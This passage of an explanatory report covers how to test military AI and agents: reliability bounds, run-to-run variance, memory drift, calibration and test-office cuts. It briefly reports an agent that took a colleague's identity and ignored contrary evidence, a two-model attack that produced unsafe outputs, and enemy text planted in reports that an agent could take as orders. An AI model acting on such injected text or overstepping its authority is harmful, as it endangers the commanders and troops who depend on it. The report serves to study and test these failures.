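| More homogeneous cells (above 99% or below 1%) | 49% | 34% |
| Bad cells made rarer in use | 71% | 48% |

Partition testing did better than random testing in every comparison, but usually not by much. With the original settings, 32 random tests found failures as often as 25 partitioned ones, so seven more random tests made up the difference. The simulations were noisy. Another run with the same settings gave 75% for partition testing and 66% for random testing, but a direct calculation gives about 67% for partition testing, so the first run was more typical.

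Hamlet and Taylor concluded that homogeneity matters surprisingly little, but their figures are less clear. They say that random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing in simulations of this kind. Yet with the most homogeneous cells, the figures were 34% for random testing and 49% for partition testing, a ratio of about 0.69. They printed 0.85 for that row, perhaps because they averaged ratios from separate runs. Still, the largest gap between the two methods came from making the bad cells rare in use, so that random tests seldom reached them while partition testers still visited each one.

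They explain that partitions help only by sending more tests to places where failures are likely. A few cells with a high failure rate are therefore more useful than many neatly drawn cells with ordinary failure rates. They proposed suspicion testing, in which testers concentrate on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that changed late in the project, or that worries its designers. For the drone, this might mean extra flights at dusk because an engineer rewrote the exposure control a week before the trials.

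Suspicion testing is a form of debug testing, so a clean result can't show how often the system will fail in use. Once engineers have fixed the exposure control, successful flights at dusk show that the repair worked, but not that the drone is reliable in other conditions. Hamlet and Taylor were most critical of the common practice of testing one input per category, finding no failures and releasing the program. They calculated that with 100 categories, this gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. They still thought partitions were essential for organising tests, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up by chance.

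### Allotting trials in proportion

Later work on partitions showed that dividing trials among the cells in proportion to how often each cell occurs is always at least as likely to find a failure as choosing the same number of trials at random. This holds wherever the failures are.

The proof is short. Let pᵢ be the share of missions in cell i, and θᵢ the failure rate there. The overall failure rate, θ, is the average of the θᵢ weighted by the pᵢ. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

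(1 − θ)^n for random testing, and

(1 − θ₁)^(n·p₁) × (1 − θ₂)^(n·p₂) × … for proportional testing.

To compare the two methods' chances of missing every failure, we can take the logarithm of each chance and divide by n. For random testing, this gives log(1 − θ), the logarithm of the average success rate. For proportional testing, it gives the average of the logarithms of the cells' success rates. The graph of a logarithm bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Proportional testing is therefore never more likely than random testing to miss every failure. The two chances are equal only when all the cells have the same failure rate.

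The inequality also explains why the 3% bound still held when the testers divided their 100 flights among ten equally common cells. A drone with a high failure rate is no more likely to produce a clean record under proportional testing than under random testing, so a clean record from proportional testing is at least as good evidence against a high failure rate.

Suppose two cells are equally common, and the drone never fails in one and fails 20% of the time in the other. Ten random flights have a 65% chance of finding a failure, and five flights in each cell have a 67% chance. The chance falls to 36% if the testers put eight flights in the good cell and two in the bad one, and rises to 83% if they do the opposite. Proportional allocation, here five flights in each cell, is therefore only slightly better than random flights, but it protects testers from a bad guess about which cell is worse.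 Testers who know which cell is worse can do much better. According to Chen and colleagues, proportional allocation is the only safe allocation for testers who know nothing about where the failures are.

The computer scientist Simeon Ntafos criticised the method in 1998, arguing that exact proportions could require a huge number of tests and that the method makes a stronger strategy behave like a weaker one. In his simulations it barely outperformed random testing, and raising the number of tests from 100 to 4,000 only increased the chance of finding a failure from 93% to 99.95%. Chen and colleagues reply that the proportions need not be exact. A tester can start with one trial in each cell, then add each new trial to the cell that has had the fewest for its size. They add that when random testing already succeeds more than 90% of the time, no method can do much better.

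The arithmetic in their reply is correct, but Ntafos was right that the average gain is small. Researchers planted errors in published programs, divided the inputs into equal cells, and ran one test in each cell. The improvement over random testing ranged from insignificant to 27% and averaged about 7.5%.

Chen and colleagues have a better argument for the partition itself. If the drone fails under every condition in a cell, a single trial there is certain to reveal the failure. One flight in each of the earlier drone's 20 cells would always expose both foggy cells where it never succeeds. Twenty flights chosen at random from the 100 equally likely conditions would miss at least one of those two cells about 60% of the time.

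The advantage can be much larger when testers are unsure about the failure rates. Walter Gutjahr, a statistician, showed in 1999 that if there are *k* cells whose failure rates are uncertain, independent of one another and equal on average, partition testing can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

Suppose there are 20 cells, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault that makes the drone fail there every time. Nearly all missions fall in one of the cells. Twenty random flights would almost all land in that cell and repeat the same test, so they would find a fault about 0.1% of the time. One flight in each cell would give 20 separate chances to find a fault, and would find one about 2% of the time. This is an extreme case, but military missions resemble it. They consist mostly of routine flying, with a few rare situations that matter a lot.

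In this example, most of the faults the partition finds are in cells the drone will hardly ever visit, so fixing them would barely change its failure rate. Frankl and colleagues raise this objection to the whole debate. They compared test methods by how reliable a program was after engineers had fixed what the tests found, and showed that the method that finds failures most often may leave the program less reliable than another method would, because the failures it finds are trivial. They summarize the earlier studies as showing that random testing does surprisingly well but is seldom better than partition testing, and that partition testing can be much better in some situations, though nobody knows how common these are.

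Frankl and colleagues measured a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, though they acknowledged that consequences can vary greatly. An earlier result, which Chen and colleagues describe, takes consequences into account. Testers get the lowest upper bound on the expected harm from failures after a failure-free test if they allot trials in proportion to each cell's probability multiplied by the harm a failure there would do. Suppose a tenth of the drone's missions are near towns, and a false report there does ten times as much harm as one over open country. Then 53% of the test flights should be near towns.

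All these allocations depend on the mission mix, which the Institute for Defense Analyses warned that testers may not know. How much weight to give a false report near a town is also partly a political judgement. Testers can still use rough proportions, and a plan that gives most of the flights to common conditions and at least one to every cell will usually do reasonably well. But they can't then claim the exact 3% bound.

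### Two orders in one category

Grouping by consequence is harder when a system's outputs are plans instead of sightings. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that choose their own steps toward a goal, use software tools and remember earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced one such project, Agent Network, whose AI agents will scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

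Richard and colleagues imagine a system that tracks military units and recommends where to send them. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes reassigning the unit that is screening the main attacking force an hour before the attack begins, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A tester who sorts the system's outputs by type would put both proposals in the category "unit reassignment" and sample one of them. If the tester sampled the maintenance proposal, they would record a success for the whole category.

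The example is hypothetical. Richard and colleagues ran no experiments but inferred the problem by comparing the properties of these systems with 240 documented testing practices, mostly from American, British and NATO sources. The logic is the same as for the drone's mixed cells, except that a tester could list the drone's five levels of clutter and fly each one. Here, a tester could list every unit and data source and still not have a list of the moves the system could build from them. With 40 units, 10 tasks and 24 possible hours, there are 9,600 single moves and about 46 million pairs of moves. A pair can be dangerous even if each move is harmless alone, for example if two units can each cover a bridge and the system sends both away.

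Testers can deal with this example by refining the grid. They could add a line between units that protect an attack and units that don't, and another for the time left before the attack. The two moves would then fall in different cells. But next week the maintenance unit may be the only one that can repair the attacking force's bridging equipment, and moving it would be just as disastrous. Its type, size and destination would be the same as before, but its place in the plan would have changed. Testers who wrote their categories a year earlier would have had to foresee that plan.

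A fixed partition can do better if its categories describe consequences instead of units. Testers can write down a category such as "leaves the main force without protection" in advance, without listing every move that belongs to it. They could then search for moves in that category, and engineers could build in a check that stops such moves before anyone acts on them. Richard and colleagues recommend something similar when they argue that testers should define the limits of the system's authority and judge its whole sequence of steps against them. Someone still has to recognise that a move leaves the force unprotected, and a check that relies on an out-of-date map will sometimes get this wrong.

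Testers also have to think of a consequence before they can base a category on it. Some partition would separate every harmful move from every harmless one, just as some partition separates the drone's 83 good conditions from its 17 bad ones, but knowing that it exists doesn't help testers draw it. Categories based on consequences can cover the disasters that experienced officers already worry about, which is probably most of the value available, but testers can't rely on any partition fixed in advance to cover the rest.

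Random sampling does not need good categories. If testers could draw planning problems at random from those the system will face, and experts could judge every answer, a test with no failures would put an upper bound on the rate of bad recommendations, even if the problems had been badly sorted. The bound would not reflect how serious each failure was, so leaving an attacking force exposed would count the same as misplacing a repair crew. The bound would also hold only if the system responded to a given problem in the same way from one trial to the next, which Richard and colleagues doubt of systems that keep memories of their earlier work.

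## Systems that change between trials

The drone's upper bound of 9.5% comes from pooling 30 flights, which assumes that the drone did not change between them. If engineers updated its software after the twentieth flight, the formula still gives a valid bound, but only on the average failure rate over the 30 flights. A drone that never failed before the update and fails on 20% of missions after it has an average failure rate of 6.7%, and an 11% chance of making all 30 flights without a failure. The commander will be using the updated drone, and its ten flights alone give an upper bound of 26%.

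A system can differ from one trial to the next in four ways. Its outputs can vary even when nobody has changed anything. It may retain information from earlier trials. Someone may update its software, its model or the tools it uses. And its components may behave differently once engineers combine them. For the drone's vision software, updates are the main concern. All four apply to agents built on language models, such as one that recommends where to send military units.

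### Eight assumptions behind military tests

In their August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues asked what established test methods assume about the systems they test. They drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly by defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies. They included a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They recorded an assumption only if the description of a method stated or directly implied it. To help interpret the documents, they also interviewed a dozen people they knew in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military policy.

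They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes | Invent new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs when they design the test | Choose what to look up as it works |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Gain new tools, databases and helper agents |
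| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Take a different route after a small early variation |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change its behaviour as its memory grows |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Act on text that another agent has just written |
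| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and stop it in time | Act too fast, or through too many helpers, to follow |

The number of practices makes the review look more conclusive than it is. It draws on public documents, so classified programmes may already deal with some of these problems, and people on test ranges do many useful things that nobody writes down. The weaknesses are also inferences rather than test results. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability but don't assess how testers could establish it, because that takes experiments with human operators, which the practices they collected did not include. This is a large gap, since militaries often answer doubts about an agent by promising that an officer will check its recommendations.

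### Following an agent through a task

Suppose an officer asks a planning agent to get fuel to a battalion by dawn. The agent looks up the battalion's position, searches for routes, and finds a bridge rated at 60 tonnes in an old report. It notes that the bridge is usable, chooses heavy trucks, cancels another unit's booking to get an escort, reserves the fuel and writes the plan. Halfway through, one of its searches returns an engineer's message that the bridge was damaged last week, but the agent does nothing about it.

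A tester who graded only the final plan might pass it, because the route, loads and timings fit together and the cancelled booking does not appear in it. A tester who graded each step separately would pass most of the steps, since heavy trucks are a sensible choice if the bridge can carry them. To catch both problems, the tester has to treat one complete run of the agent as one trial and examine the whole sequence, including what the agent read and what it changed along the way.

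Real agents fail in similar ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

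Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In half of them, the error that led to the failure appeared within about the first 18% of the run. In 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs. Because the sample included only failures, the figures describe how agents fail, not how often.

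### From steps to tasks

Testers might hope to calculate an agent's reliability on a task from its reliability on each step. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99^20, or 82%. At 69 steps, the chance falls below half.

The 82% estimate can be too low if errors at different steps are not independent. A few confusing tasks may cause most of the errors. In the extreme case, the agent fails every step of 1% of tasks and makes no errors on the rest, so it succeeds at 99% of steps and 99% of tasks. An agent may also notice its mistakes. If it corrected half of them, it would complete about 90% of tasks.

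The figure can also be too high, though only slightly if each step succeeds 99% of the time within the task. Twenty 1% chances of failure add up to at most 20%, so the agent would complete at least 80% of tasks. The figure could be much too high if testers measured the 99% on isolated steps and the agent does worse in the middle of a long task. If its chance of getting the next step right, having made no errors so far, fell steadily from 99% at the first step to 95% at the twentieth, it would complete only 54% of tasks without an error.

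Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a decline of this kind. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. All but the two smallest models almost always got the first total right, but within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected this way, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Current agents may therefore avoid this effect, but they can still act on a wrong fact they wrote down earlier.

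An agent's ability to repair its errors matters more as tasks get longer. In an illustrative calculation by Wang and colleagues, an agent introduces an error on 3% of steps, and each further step has a 5% chance of making the damage irreversible. On tasks of 100 steps, the agent avoids irreversible failure about one time in ten if it never repairs an error, and about six times in ten if it has a 25% chance of repair at each step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the independence of errors as a useful baseline assumption rather than an established law, and concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Testers therefore have to run the whole task many times to find out how often each happens.

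### Variation between identical runs

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. Engineers can turn this off by setting a control called temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely word. Even then, identical runs can give different results, because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change a word, and one changed word can lead an agent to take different actions.

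Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 software repair tasks. They ran 12 combinations of model, supporting software and temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove it. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the agent, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them five times in a row, so it was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

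More capable models do not seem to be much more consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on each task. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Even the newest models had only modest average scores. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task.

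An agent's overall success rate can stay steady between runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the overall success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points over three complete reruns. An agent that passed or failed each of 500 tasks by coin toss would have a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Results for individual tasks are more informative, and they depend on the model. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same result in all three runs on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for two other models.

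Random variation alone does not invalidate the statistics. If a system fails unpredictably on 5% of its missions, its failure rate is 5%, and testers can bound that rate in the usual way. But one success in a scenario is only weak evidence that the system will succeed in the same scenario again.

### Memory

An agent that keeps notes between tasks may be a slightly different system after every trial. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, 2019) pointed out that an adaptive system may learn from the test itself, so repeating the test could give a different result every time. If a planning agent fails a problem on Monday and solves it on Tuesday, it may have become better at planning, or it may just remember the problem.

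Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks ships for a naval task group and hands its picture of the area from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences mixed with sightings, so an officer coming on duty can't tell which contacts someone has actually seen. The evidence from the original tests is now out of date, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software.

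Stored memories can change what an agent does even when they are unrelated to its task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models facts about a user's private life and then set them professional tasks. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. When the memories showed a trait such as impatience, the models changed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to maximize the effect.

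### Updates and combined components

Engineers may not think of every change to a system as an update. For example, they often compress a model or convert it to another format before installing it. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that this can introduce defects that slow a model without making it fail outright, and that traditional tests have trouble finding them. A drone's software might pass its tests on a laboratory computer, then take too long to recognise a tank on the smaller computer in the aircraft.

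An agent's surroundings can also change, as when administrators move databases or developers alter the tools the agent calls. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the same tests over time to find out whether an agent's reliability has declined.

Components that pass their own tests can also fail together. Richard and colleagues describe three agents that plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for the same operation. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces. The conflict appears only when another agent merges the plans, so testing each agent alone would not reveal it. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather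 than a planning team, but it shows that two models can be less safe together than either is alone.

The arrangement of the components matters too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Agents in a flat network still completed 53% of tasks, while those in chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat network did better because correct information could reach agents by another path.

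### Freezing the system

One solution is to freeze the system. Testers record the exact model, software, settings and tools, allow no changes, and test again before any update. This works well for the drone's vision software. If nobody alters its parameters and it remembers nothing from earlier flights, 30 flights with one version count as 30 trials of the same system.

It can work for an agent too, if testers clear its memory before each run and give it a saved copy of the data it needs. The agent's outputs will still vary, but the process that produces them will stay the same. Richard and colleagues argue that independence becomes less credible when each step affects the next. This applies to steps within a run, but runs that start from the same state can still be independent. If testers also draw the tasks at random from the mission mix, 299 runs without a failure support a failure rate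 below 1%, just as they would for the drone.

Restoring a system's software without clearing its memory may not restore its original behavior. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. With the memories still in place, its responses remained almost as far from the original ones as they had been before the restoration. The memories may have carried the change forward, or the extra text may simply have altered the responses. Clearing the memories as well would give the model exactly the same input as at the start.

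Test results apply only to the system as it was frozen for testing. A naval unit may want an agent because it remembers what happened on the last watch. Clearing the agent's memory every night keeps the tests valid, but the morning watch then loses its record of earlier events. If the unit keeps the memory, the agent in use soon differs from the one that passed. Outside data is even harder to freeze, because an agent that reads today's intelligence has to read reports that did not exist during testing. An enemy could plant text in those reports that the agent mistakes for an order. A frozen weapon can also fall behind its opponents, which is one reason US policy requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI weapons quickly.

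Testers can deal with part of this by treating memory as another test condition, like weather. They could start each run with memories that agents built up during exercises, rather than with an empty memory. But they would have to know what an agent is likely to remember after a month of war, which is a coverage problem.

Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent that passed its tests and occasionally giving it the same inputs as the agent in service. If their outputs differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the behaviour of the agent in service has probably changed. Someone still has to judge whether the change is for the worse, since that agent may have learned something useful.

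## How test results produce overconfidence

A commander deciding whether to rely on the drone will probably never read the records of its 30 flights. They may see only one line in a briefing, "100% success in testing", with no mention of the dry range, the software version or the 9.5% upper bound. A commander who then plans on the drone never missing a tank is overconfident. *Overconfidence* is belief in a system that exceeds what the evidence supports. Someone who was sure that the drone fails on only one mission in a thousand would be overconfident even if that were true, because 30 flights can't show it.

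Software can be overconfident too. Many recognition programs attach a score to each answer, such as "tank, 95%". The program is overconfident if fewer than 95% of the answers with that score are right. Inflated scores can mislead an otherwise careful commander, but a commander can also trust a program too much even when its scores are accurate.

### Calibration

A program's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often its answers are right. Suppose testers collect 200 tank reports that the drone made in good light and 200 that it made at dusk, and check each one against what was there.

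| Score | Reports in each light | Correct in good light | Correct at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
| 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) |
| 95% | 100 | 95 (95%) | 70 (70%) |

In good light the scores are calibrated. At dusk the average score is still 82.5%, but only 57.5% of the reports are correct. A unit that fires at dusk on every report scored above 90% would expect five mistakes in a hundred but make 30. Reports with higher scores are still more often right at dusk, so the unit could use the scores to decide which reports to check first.

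A program can be well calibrated without being competent. If half the vehicles on a range are tanks, a program that gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish tanks from other vehicles.

Testers also need many trials to check the high scores, which are the ones people act on. If the drone gives 20 reports a score of 99% and all 20 are correct, the true share of correct reports at that score could still be as low as 86%. Testers would need 299 such reports without an error to show that the share is above 99%, the same number as for the failure rate.

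### When conditions change

Engineers often calibrate a trained program by adjusting its confidence scores to match its accuracy on a set of test images. The adjusted scores depend on what those images contain.

Suppose the test set contains 100 tanks and 100 tractors. The drone's software detects a long, thin shape on 90 of the tanks and 10 of the tractors. Since 90 of the 100 vehicles with that shape are tanks, engineers set the software to report 90% confidence that any such vehicle is a tank. The drone then goes to a farming region with 100 tanks and 900 tractors, where the software detects the shape on 90 tanks and 90 tractors. It still reports 90% confidence, but only half of the vehicles with that shape are tanks. The software's detection rate for each kind of vehicle is the same as in the test, but its confidence is now too high because the mix of vehicles has changed.

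If the unit knows roughly how many tractors there are, engineers can recalculate the score. Fog is harder to correct for, because it can change how often the software finds the shape on each kind of vehicle. Engineers would then need new, correctly labeled images taken in the fog to find the right score.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures that were blurred or otherwise degraded by increasing amounts. Calibration worsened as the degradation increased, whichever method produced the scores, and good calibration on ordinary test pictures was a poor guide to calibration on degraded ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best. Those networks are old now, but a newer network's scores would be just as misleading in the farming example if its engineers calibrated it on the wrong mix. According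 to the one general's account, the Air Force program that was 90% confident but about 25% accurate with a new sensor failed in the same way.

Language models raise a related problem because they usually answer in prose, without a score. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that these models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which may lead operators to defer to them too much. An eight-digit grid reference looks carefully measured even if the model made it up. They cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Current models may do much better, but the wide range is a good reason not to trust a model on one task because it did well on another. Kane and Chaudhry also expect the opposite mistake. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators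 may learn to distrust it and work around it, even where it is reliable.

### How a narrow result becomes a broad claim

Suppose the drone's full test report describes 30 successful flights over a dry range in June, with vehicles in the open. The programme office shortens this to "100% success rate". A press officer writes that the drone performed flawlessly in realistic trials, and a minister tells parliament that it can find tanks. Nobody lied, and each had a reason to be brief. But the minister's claim covers fog and woodland, where nobody has flown the drone.

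A success rate reported without a confidence interval doesn't show how many trials were run. A 90% success rate could come from nine successes in ten trials or 900 in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100% in the smaller test, and from 88% to 92% in the larger one.

The choice of scenario can matter even more than the number of trials. A *demonstration* shows that a system can succeed at a task at least once, while an *evaluation* estimates how often it will succeed under stated conditions. Suppose a commander wants to know whether the drone succeeds in 60% of conditions or 95%. If its developer picks a condition in which it always works, the demonstration will succeed either way and won't help the commander tell which figure is right. If someone else draws three conditions at random, a 95% drone has an 86% chance of succeeding in all three, compared with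 22% for a 60% drone. Three successes would then be moderate evidence for the 95% figure.

Developers have good reasons to choose easy scenarios. Range time is expensive, and a demonstration for visiting generals is wasted if rain grounds the drone. Demonstrations can also rule out systems, since a drone that fails in conditions its developer chose is probably not ready. But a successful demonstration can make officials overconfident if they treat it as an evaluation. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy set July as the deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry write that these were meant to prove that the strategy had produced real capability, and that the department missed the deadline. Even if it had met the deadline, the demonstrations would not have shown how often the systems fail.

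Explaining failures away can turn a mediocre record into a perfect one. Suppose the drone fails four times in 30 flights. Engineers trace two failures to a bug they have since fixed, blame the third on jamming, which they consider unrepresentative, and attribute the fourth to operator error. They report 26 successes in 26 flights. The upper bound on the failure rate falls from about 28% to 11%, although the drone has made no additional flights.

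All four explanations could be correct. But under the Pentagon's definition, jamming and operator error can both cause a weapon to fail, so at least two of the four failures should stay in the record. The repaired bug is a better reason to exclude a failure, but the repaired software is a new version that needs its own test flights. Retesting a system until it passes has a similar effect on the record, because summaries tend to omit the failed attempts.

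### The DASH-2 planning exercise

In mid-2025 the US Air Force ran DASH-2 near Las Vegas. The exercise was the second in a series of "decision advantage sprints" for teams of people and software. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that match aircraft and weapons to targets. Planners working without the tools then competed against planners using them.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped to run the series, gave the results to reporters that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. But the general said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise,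 Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a plan might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. An officer could easily miss that mistake, because the weapon, the aircraft and the target all look right in the written plan.

In the remarks the two outlets reported, the general did not say how many planning problems the software attempted or what share of its plans would have failed. Even one run would be convincing evidence of the software's speed, because a computer's running time varies little compared with a 400-fold difference, and one bad plan is enough to show that bad plans occur. But neither observation gives the failure rate, which a commander needs to decide how closely to check the plans.

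The ten plans are also a poor substitute for ten trials. If they were all made for the same problem and the software did not account for cloud, all ten could contain the same mistake. Even ten independent plans with no faults would leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Seven teams built different tools, so one tool's result may not apply to another.

The eight seconds also don't seem to include the time an officer needs to check the plans. If checking takes two minutes per plan and half the plans are usable, each usable plan takes about four minutes. The software's advantage then shrinks from 400-fold to about 1.3-fold, assuming all the human plans are usable and need no checking. Under the same assumption, if checking takes ten seconds and 90% of the software's plans are usable, the advantage is still about 27-fold. Without figures for checking time and the share of usable plans,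 we can't tell whether the software speeds up planning greatly or only modestly.

The Air Force's press release made a much stronger claim than the general did. In it, Colonel Jonathan Zall said that DASH-2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". That is true if it means only that people and software worked together on a problem, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the combination works well enough to use.

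The general blamed the errors on the two-week schedule and said that a tool for real use would take longer to build. His explanation is plausible, and software built that quickly is a poor guide to what current models can do. But a better tool would need its own test, including a count of its mistakes. The Air Force had claimed that in DASH-1, the previous exercise, AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people. As with the comparison of two drones, telling a 10% error rate from a 20% one would take about 157 independent plans from each side, so the exercise may have been too small to detect a difference in mistakes.

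Figures from real operations can have the same gap. Kane and Chaudhry describe how American forces used a language model, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. The total measures output, and would be the same whether ten of the targets were wrong or a hundred.

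### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Someone outside a programme has less reason to accept its favourable account of a test. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, in 1983 to provide an outside check. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite the rifles that jammed in Vietnam as one of the scandals behind the decision (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Officials told CNN that the office cannot legally shut a programme down, so much of its influence depends on its staff finding problems and on other people reading about them.

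On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order left 30.

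On 30 June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Weapon Systems Testing*. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some were responsible for kinds of weapon they knew little about. They told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not report a defective weapon that had slipped through, and the recent loss of colleagues may have influenced the staff's view, but they are best placed to know which test plans nobody has time to read.

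The office's oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the staff cuts and nearly six afterwards. GAO recorded a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026, which brings the ratio below four. These ratios are crude because they count administrative staff and leave out military officers.

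In February 2026 the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a streamlined route for getting new equipment into service quickly (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The office's staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. The cuts also ended the office's support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose analysts wrote several of the studies of autonomous systems discussed earlier. Losing the contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

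AI programmes are under particular time pressure. The January strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, and it created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. Thirty days is long enough for thousands of automated runs on stored problems, but probably too short to watch officers use a new model through a full exercise, find the weak points and try again.

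### The case for speed

Hegseth estimated that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year and said it would mean "that warfighters get what they need faster", DefenseScoop reported. Independent evidence supports some of the complaint about slow testing. In an earlier review, in December 2025, GAO found that most of the Pentagon's test policies did not fully reflect leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds.

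Like the department's guidebook on autonomous systems, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for the stages of testing to overlap. It also calls for using data from every stage, including the manufacturer's. Problems found early are cheaper to fix. But the more DOT&E relies on manufacturers' data, the more it relies on the scenarios they chose, so it needs staff who can tell which results to discount.

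The strongest argument for speed is that delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a unit loses four soldiers a month to ambushes, and a working drone would halve those losses. Three more months of testing would then mean six more deaths. Suppose also that a bad drone would cause two extra deaths a month, and that it would take a year to establish that the drone was to blame. Fielding a bad drone now would then cause 24 deaths. If the extra testing would reliably expose a bad drone, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a bad one is above 20%, because at 20% the expected deaths from fielding now (0.2 × 24) equal those from waiting (0.8 × 6).

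If the unit could recognise a bad drone within three months instead of a year, the break-even chance would rise to 50%. The case for fielding quickly is therefore stronger when someone watches closely for failures and can withdraw the system. Cutting the staff who oversee tests weakens that case unless others watch for failures.

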